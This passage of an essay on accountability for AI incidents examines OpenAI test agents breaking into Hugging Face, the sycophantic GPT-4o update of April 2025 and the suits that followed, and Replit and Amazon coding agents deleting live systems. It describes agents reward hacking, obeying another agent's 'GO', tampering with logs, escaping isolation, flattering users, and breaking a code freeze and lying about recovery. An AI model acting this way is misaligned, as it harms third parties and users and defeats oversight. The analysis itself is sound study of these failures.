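The agents' written reasoning also suggests that vague instructions were not the main problem. One agent recognised that its task was to attack the assigned target, "not external HF", and paused. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on, describing the message as authorisation. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and left.

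"GO" isn't a directive in the usual sense, because no person wrote it, but it worked like one. The finance director at the furniture shop can ask the team lead what she meant by "be generous", but there is no person to ask about an order that one agent gave another. OpenAI can answer only for having trained agents that accepted the order.

### Reward hacking

OpenAI's grader checked whether an agent had the right flag but not how the agent had obtained it, which left room for reward hacking. According to Greenblatt, within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on all of ExploitGym.

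OpenAI's grader rewarded the correct flag however the agents obtained it, but that doesn't explain why they attacked Hugging Face. Most of them already had the flag, so more hacking gained them no points. They had read the published version of ExploitGym, which also checks whether the agent used the intended weakness. They assumed in their reasoning that OpenAI's grader did too, and spent days trying to satisfy that check.

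This makes it harder to say whose criterion it was than with the shop's speed target, which the operations manager had picked. The people who designed the public check had done nothing wrong, since theirs was the stricter test, and OpenAI had not adopted it. The agents were trying to satisfy their own guess about how OpenAI would score them. A better grader would probably not have stopped them in July, though better grading in training might have produced agents less inclined to cheat. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

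The choice of tasks seems to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Suppose the agents discussed 100 different tasks. Then 93 came from the 198 unsolved ones and 7 from the other 700, and the ratio between the two rates is

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

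So an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, and stuck agents have more reason to ask for help, which is harmless in itself. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning, and it allowed some of them far more than its customers can buy. Still, OpenAI chose to combine persistent agents with tasks they perhaps could not do, a very large budget, and little reason to stop and report that a task was broken.

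The ExploitGym paper had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI investigated that warning after the incident, although the record of failed attempts existed beforehand.

Reward hacking complicates accountability because the owner of a measure can usually foresee that a system will find some way to cheat, but not how. OpenAI has known about the general problem for a decade, since an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle, collecting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Its engineers can therefore claim only that they didn't know about this instance. OpenAI also argues that cheating is difficult to distinguish from a useful shortcut in training, because an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a user wants.

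Cheating also spoils the evidence people need to judge a system. OpenAI wanted to use the scores to measure how dangerous its models were. An agent that copies an answer gets credit for a skill it hasn't demonstrated, while the skill it used to get the answer doesn't appear in the score. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating by tampering with their logs. OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the records its graders and monitors rely on, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders rather than people. If the tampering had worked, the company might have been unable to reconstruct what happened.

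### What training had taught the research model

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that out-of-bounds probing became more common as the run went on. The agents searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Sometimes this earned a reward. OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent took over the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. Another agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded.

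Unauthorised messages between agents changed in a similar way. Their overall rate stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run. OpenAI thinks this behaviour spread from legitimate exercises in which it trained agents to work together.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison of setups because OpenAI did not train a second model without those rewards to see whether it would behave better. OpenAI concludes only that reinforcement "may have contributed". But the mechanism is plausible, and Shao and colleagues describe it in general form. The message board offers a little more support. OpenAI wiped it in early July, and the agents built another within about a day of the tests restarting. Deleting their notes did not remove the tendency to leave them, which had presumably become part of the model.

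The sighting in late May was more important than an ordinary warning because OpenAI was training these research models during May and June. People noticed the unwanted behaviour while training was still shaping it. If OpenAI had paused then, it could have changed the model as well as the test environment. The furniture shop had no such opportunity, because its update arrived finished.

The 100-fold and 47-fold figures come from different comparisons, and the rise in probing is a trend over time, so nobody can add them up to get each source's share of the blame.

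### What each team could have known

The engineers who ran the training could have known that some exercises were broken and that agents exploit broken exercises. They are partly excused because they could not have read millions of attempts themselves, and because OpenAI found the trends afterwards, with monitoring it had improved for the purpose.

The internal team that saw the message board in late May could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but it did see that the isolation meant to keep agents off the internet had failed. A later investigation found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, in unrelated work. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack, but a closer look in May might have turned up Hugging Face's name.

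The responders on 27 June had the clearest view, since they had connected the alert, the message board and the test. Their advice is easier to understand given that security staff mostly look for outside attackers, and they had traced the suspicious activity to the company's own hacking test. Attacks by the agents may have looked like a normal part of that test. But the agents were attacking the wrong things, and somebody needed to ask why.

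The leaders of the response could say that they hadn't heard about the agents' message board by 5 July, but they still had grounds to ask whether the tests should restart two days later. Responders had found evidence that someone had gained full control of a shared service, and they revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI reasonably points out that all this is easier to see with hindsight. It describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents came together. Most of the many alerts a large company gets lead nowhere. But within six weeks OpenAI had a sighting, an alert and an outage, all involving the same shared service.

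No team seems to have had all the information, but that doesn't create a responsibility gap, because all of it was inside one company. OpenAI's new plan sets out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. The company describes this as clarifying decision rights, so those rights were presumably unclear before. Whoever designed the old process is therefore a better candidate for blame than the person on call on 27 June.

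### Who answered, and to whom

OpenAI explained the incident fairly fully in public, in a 37-page technical report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Its account refers to "an internal team", on-call staff and leaders, but doesn't identify the individuals who made each decision. Readers can criticise the account, but they can't question those people or penalise the company, so under Bovens's definition of accountability it mostly just provides information. OpenAI also briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee, which has some authority over the company, but those discussions are private.

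OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, for an outside assessment. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their analysis is 91 pages long.

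The assessment's main limitation is that OpenAI asked for it to cover only 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to those dates. The sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the response to the outage all came earlier. So independent investigators examined what the agents did, but nearly everything the public knows about what people did comes from OpenAI. METR has itself called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and those would presumably have to include the human decisions.

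Hugging Face responded to OpenAI mainly as a partner. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for "radical transparency", including the details of the hack, and for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its cybersecurity models, and the two companies investigated together. Hugging Face brought neither of the two lawsuits that followed in the autumn. The customers whose datasets the agents accessed have no obvious say in anything the two companies settle between themselves.

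State attorneys general can demand more of OpenAI because they can compel answers and ask courts for penalties. On 4 August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama opened an investigation and issued a subpoena. California served its own subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November under its unfair competition law, also claiming that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. The state wants a court order changing those practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

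In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. If the allegations are true, an apparently candid public report left out much of what a regulator would want to know. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson says the state appears to be singling OpenAI out over something every major AI lab has found.

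SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that by early August Anthropic, like OpenAI, had described models going beyond their instructions to reach the web and get around other companies' security. Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models and attributed it to a configuration mistake in a test run by Irregular, an outside company it had hired. Because Meta supplied the model and Irregular ran the test, each can point to the other's role, whereas OpenAI had no outside tester to blame.

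### Why hacking law fits badly

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would probably start with the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Another offence covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. Carelessness about whether one's software will break into someone else's computer is not enough for either offence.

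The offence lies in knowingly hacking a website, security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company's criminal intent normally has to come from its employees. OpenAI's staff intended to run a hacking test inside a closed environment, and nothing public suggests that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. The closest thing to guilty knowledge is in one agent's reasoning, which described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized". But the agent itself cannot commit a crime. Nobody had brought criminal charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

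A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knew enough, because American courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided finding out. By 27 June, staff knew that agents were misusing an internal service, and they let the run continue. But the staff seem to have misunderstood the signals rather than deliberately avoided them, and what they knew concerned OpenAI's own systems.

There is a decent case for keeping the intent requirement, because without it the law could make criminals of people who enter the wrong system by mistake, or of a firm whose software malfunctions. But the requirement gives the most protection to operators who know the least about what their agents are doing, which is a poor incentive for anyone who runs hundreds of them. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the act to "AI agent operators". Johnson (2026),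 in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that experts and lawmakers were still debating whether to use the existing act, consumer regulation or a new law.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law instead. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The state law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The wording about causing access helps the nonprofit, since OpenAI plainly did cause the access in some sense. The suit also relies on a new California statute that stops defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously, but the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

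### How a negligence claim would run

Negligence looks like a better fit because it doesn't require intent. The hacking act lets some victims sue for compensation, but it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Hugging Face, or a customer whose data the agents accessed, would therefore have to prove negligence under state law.

The claimant would argue that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, because anyone who runs software built to attack computers, with its filters switched off, owes that duty to the owners of other computers. OpenAI could reply that it had no relationship with the claimant in connection with the test, and that an agent might reach the computers of a practically unlimited number of people. The claimant's argument is probably stronger, because OpenAI's own activity created the danger, rather than a stranger it had failed to restrain.

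The argument over breach would mostly concern precautions. The claimant would point to the monitors that OpenAI already had and didn't use, the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June. OpenAI would answer that it had tested the isolated environment, that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, and that measuring dangerous abilities realistically makes the public safer. These are good reasons for running the test, but not for running it unmonitored. The claimant generally couldn't use OpenAI's later improvements as proof of negligence, because American courts exclude such evidence so that defendants aren't afraid to fix things. Showing that other labs took the same risks wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI either. In 1932, an American court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs had none.

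Whether the attack was foreseeable would again depend on how it is described. California calls it "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI speaks of an outlier. Few people could have foreseen a coordinated search for test answers on Hugging Face's servers. It was much easier to foresee that agents might get onto the internet and misuse other people's systems, since some had reached the internet in May.

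Causation is hard for the claimant to prove. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would have raised an alarm a day early doesn't show that monitoring would have prevented the break-in. An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the run continued after an alarm went off. The claimant would do better to argue that the company's whole response was careless, including what staff did with alerts, than to rely on one missing tool.

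The claim might still fail because American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial harm, with no injury or property damage. Hugging Face had to investigate, replace credentials and repair its defences, and a court might treat most of those costs as purely financial. A customer whose dataset the agents only read may have trouble showing any measurable loss. California's suit avoids this problem because the state is seeking penalties and a change in OpenAI's conduct, neither of which requires it to prove that it lost money itself.

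## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that made the model flatter its users

OpenAI's customers helped to shape a faulty version of ChatGPT by rating its answers, whereas they had no part in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in fifteen months later. OpenAI began releasing this new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such behaviour is usually called *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval.

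By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to make the model flatter users less. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A new instruction was the quickest way to counteract the effects of training, but OpenAI had to withdraw the update to remove the behaviour.

OpenAI published two accounts of its own mistake. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin". The second, published on 2 May, is much fuller, and Willison (2025) compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

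### How several improvements added up to flattery

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines reward signals such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave) and is liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects the model's behavior as much as the choice of signals does.

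The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If w is the thumbs signal's share of the total weight, the scores are

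honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. When w is 20%, the model still learns honesty, but at 40% it learns flattery, even though nobody has changed the main signal or asked for flattery. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

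OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It thinks the thumbs signal probably amplified the shift, because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect, and it doesn't explain what the fresher data did. It also doesn't report retraining the model with one change left out, the obvious way to check. The thumbs signal is therefore a likely contributor, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from it.

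### What the users contributed

Users helped to cause the change in ChatGPT's behaviour without directing it. A user who presses thumbs-up is commenting on one answer, but OpenAI used a great many of these ratings as a criterion for optimising ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Someone who liked a kind reply about their poem was not asking ChatGPT to agree with a stranger who believed that his family was spying on him.

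The users who rated answers bear some causal responsibility, but not much. Presumably no single rating was a *but-for cause*, a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. Each approving rating arguably does count under the looser test that Porter and colleagues use, because it could belong to a set of ratings just large enough to shift the model, in which every rating was needed. But these users didn't set the weights and could not have foreseen the result. Most probably didn't know that the model had changed, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

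A rating records how an answer feels at the time. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who rated the answers may also not have been the ones who suffered from the flattery. These limits of ratings weaken the objection that OpenAI was only giving people what they had said they wanted, and that overruling them would be paternalistic.

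Users' ratings helped shape the update, which makes it a case of the problem of many hands on an enormous scale. But there is no responsibility gap, because OpenAI alone decided how to use the ratings. The company accepts this, writing that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

### The decision to release

Before the launch, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about how the model behaved. The results generally looked good in both the offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, and the A/B test, a live comparison in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

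The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges these comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so good ratings were likely whether or not the answers had become more useful. This resembles reward hacking, except that the model broke no rule to get its score. OpenAI says the A/B tests lacked the right signals, but doesn't mention that it used the same kind of feedback to train the model and to approve it.

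OpenAI's release process didn't include a separate test for sycophancy, which might have caught the problem. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but the problem here was the model's behavior towards ordinary users.

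OpenAI writes that it then had to choose whether to launch an update with good metrics or hold it back because of its testers' subjective doubts. It says "We decided to launch" but does not identify who made the decision.

The *New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This account describes a sharper disagreement than OpenAI's post does and gives a more commercial reason for the launch, since people can return to a product even when it isn't good for them. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI counts usage among its measures, but they give different impressions of what the company was trying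 to achieve.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) also reports that in March, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them. The emails suggest that some people were growing unusually attached to the model before the April update.

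After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Under these rules, the April testers' unease could have stopped the release. But OpenAI set these rules itself, and its post gives no outsider the power to check whether it follows them.

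### A decision with an owner

The launch resembles the earlier invented example of a company that splits a model release among four teams. The people who worked on memory or fresher data have a fair excuse, since each change looked beneficial in its own tests. But OpenAI evaluates the combined model before every launch, so somebody had the job of checking the whole model, and somebody approved it.

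Those who approved the launch had full control over it but only partial knowledge of the model. They apparently did not know that it was sycophantic, but the company knew that sycophancy was a risk, and the testers it employed to look for odd behaviour had noticed some. In the approvers' defence, testers probably have vague misgivings about many models, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. A live comparison with real users is also usually better evidence than a colleague's taste. Still, OpenAI could easily have delayed the update, rather than cancelling it, while someone worked out what the testers were sensing. Nothing in either of its accounts suggests that the update was urgent.

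So this was a traceable decision, not a responsibility gap. OpenAI could trace it because the company knew which changes had gone into the update and what each check had found. It could undo the update because it had kept the old version, but it could not undo the conversations people had already had. The public can trace the decision only as far as the company. Like OpenAI's later report on the Hugging Face break-in, the two posts provide information rather than accountability in Bovens's sense, whereas a court can demand answers and impose a penalty.

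### Raine v. OpenAI

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' lawsuit, filed in August 2025 against OpenAI and Altman, concerns the version he used and the choices behind it.

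Adam's family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. They say Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. They allege that it validated his plans to end his life, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint, which calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". No court has tested these allegations at trial.

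OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, the company's November 2025 court answer listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes and questioned whether any cause could be identified. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The company also pointed to Adam Raine's earlier mental health problems. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI says the chats show that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told it he had repeatedly reached out to people around him.

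PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" and said it "tries to find fault in everyone else". OpenAI says the complaint quoted selectively and left out context. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't judge which side describes them more fairly.

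OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use is the weakest part of its defence, at least morally. Terms of use are instructions to the user, and they can shift responsibility only if it is reasonable to expect the user to follow them. It is hard to expect that of someone in a suicidal crisis, and even harder to expect it of a child. If the monitoring system flagged Adam's messages, as the family alleges, OpenAI will also find it hard to call his use unforeseeable, though an automatic flag doesn't show that any employee saw it.

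The argument about causation is stronger. Earlier illness doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed, because a death can have several causes. A hundred good answers don't rule it out either if other answers did harm. But the family has to prove that ChatGPT contributed, and it is very hard to show what a person would have done without a particular series of conversations. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

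The sycophancy post may support the family's claim that OpenAI tested its product inadequately. OpenAI admitted that its release process in late April 2025 had no specific test for sycophancy, so earlier versions were presumably released without one too. The post doesn't show that the version Adam used was dangerously sycophantic, and by OpenAI's account the main reward signal was still limiting flattery when he used it.

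### The related suits

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, and others after that. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy put twelve cases, including the Raines', under common management. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' motion concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, but warns that the motion is partisan.

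The lawyers who asked for coordination say that a combination of features fosters psychological dependency, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going and constant availability. They also say that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. This argument about design is much the same in every case, while OpenAI's argument about misuse depends on what each person typed, what else was happening in their life and what ChatGPT replied. Coordination lets the court manage the shared questions together, but it can't settle causation for all the cases at once.

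The suits also differ in timing, so they should not all be treated as consequences of the April 2025 update, though some plaintiffs may have used ChatGPT while it was live. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT harmed him after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI introduced that model in May 2024, almost a year before the update. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old whose father is also suing, died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI rolled the update back.

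Journalists have found more cases than have reached the courts. The *New York Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases are good reason to investigate, but we can't tell from them how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have been talking to it during a crisis even if it had no effect on them.

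By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect at least 50, according to Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In a related federal case, a judge declined in April to make the plaintiff wait for the state courts, according to Courthouse News, but that ruling was procedural and did not address fault.

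A central dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules of product liability. Courts have usually treated software that way. If they do so here, the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence, and what OpenAI's staff knew and decided before each release will matter much more.

States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), but OpenAI describes the April 2025 flattery as an accident of combining rewards. The best evidence on whether it was an accident would be the company's internal records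 of why it added the thumbs signal, how it set the weights and what it said to the testers it overruled. Litigation is one of the few ways outsiders can get those records.

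## Coding agents that deleted live systems: Replit and Amazon

OpenAI accepted the blame for its flattering update. Other companies have given different explanations for similar accidents with their AI products. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it in plain language, deleted a customer's live database, and Replit's chief executive apologised. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business stopped working after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, which Amazon called user error.

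Both accidents happened in *production*, the system that real customers use, not the development copy where people try things out.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business network SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it. By the eighth day he doubted the agent's honesty. He thought an apology email it had written at his request contained lies or half-truths, according to Tom's Hardware. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live company database. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives, the product of months of work.

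Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing was to change. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and it rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. These statements are poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause. Many news reports treated them as a confession.

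Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible", offered a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. Masad announced changes to access and recovery, which don't explain why the agent ran the command.

### The Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the coding agent Kiro make changes to a system, according to GeekWire's summary of what four sources told the *Financial Times*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The public learned of the accident two months later, when the newspaper published its report late on 19 February 2026. Amazon replied the next day, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

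In its reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson called the event "brief", but Amazon gave no duration in its published reply, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. The report of the deletion also comes only from those sources, and Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it.

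Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. By that account, the newspaper was right that a second event had occurred but named the wrong division.

### Who held which role

| Role | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon, December 2025 |
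|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Lemkin | AWS engineers |
| Planned the deletion | The agent | Kiro, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Held the permissions | The agent, through access that Replit gave it | An engineer, whose access Kiro used |
| Approved the deletion | Nobody; Lemkin had forbidden changes | Not known |
| Executed it | The agent | Kiro, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Checked the work | Mostly the agent; Lemkin afterwards | Not known; AWS did not yet require peer review |

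This is an example of role fluidity with damaging results. At Replit the agent planned, edited, ran commands and reported on its own results, so Lemkin depended on it to tell him whether it was working properly. He says it invented data and lied about test results. He tried to take back the power of approval by declaring a freeze, but the agent could still act without him. He took back the job of checking only when he stopped relying on the agent's answer and tried the recovery himself.

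*Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of an article from The Verge, reports that Amazon's agent Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected, and that seems to be why the approval step didn't apply.

Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). If so, somebody had either changed that setting or approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, which suggests a changed setting, but Amazon hasn't said which it was. The difference affects how much blame the engineer deserves, because approving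 a request that says "delete the environment" is a worse mistake than switching off the prompts for a harmless job and forgetting to switch them back on.

### Instructions, goals and changes

Lemkin told Replit's agent in writing not to change anything, but the access Replit had given it allowed it to delete live data, and no software enforced his instruction. Lemkin concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products, and said that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this, according to the AI Incident Database. The wording of the task at Amazon is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers ruled out a deletion, allowed it or never thought of it.

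Much less is known about the optimisation criteria, since neither company's public explanation covers what its agent's training rewarded. An agent built to finish tasks might delete an environment and rebuild it from a template because this is an ordinary way to clear a fault in a test system. The method completes the repair, and it is a bad choice only if customers are using the system in the meantime. This explanation is a guess about Kiro, and there is even less evidence about Replit's agent.

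Amazon's leaders set a goal for 80% of its people to use Kiro every week and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Nothing shows that this goal influenced the engineers in December, but it weakens any suggestion that using the agent was purely their own idea.

Neither public account mentions a new model or tool version just before the deletion, whereas an overnight update caused the damage at the furniture shop. At Amazon, the change that mattered may have been to access permissions. Somebody misconfigured a role, the set of permissions a cloud system attaches to an account, and Amazon has not said who did it or when. At Replit, the problem was a permanent feature of the product.

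### When "user error" is fair

It is fair to blame the user for an accident of this kind if they set the agent's access, could see what it allowed and could easily have chosen a safer setting. Amazon's Kiro has a prompt on by default, so its makers have a decent excuse if an engineer turned the prompt off and then pointed the agent at a live system.

But Amazon also said that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected". If the staff member expected narrower permissions, they didn't choose the broader ones. In a large company, an administrator often sets up such roles, or an engineer inherits them from an old project. If that happened here, whoever managed the role is responsible for the error, and that person may never have used Kiro.

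Amazon also argued that the involvement of AI was a "coincidence" because "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but a person didn't. This is a good reply because companies give engineers wide access partly on the assumption that they will hesitate before deleting something customers are using. The same access may be dangerous when given to a fast agent that doesn't hesitate. If the *Financial Times* is right about the deletion, the wide access and Kiro's choice were both but-for causes, and neither was a coincidence.

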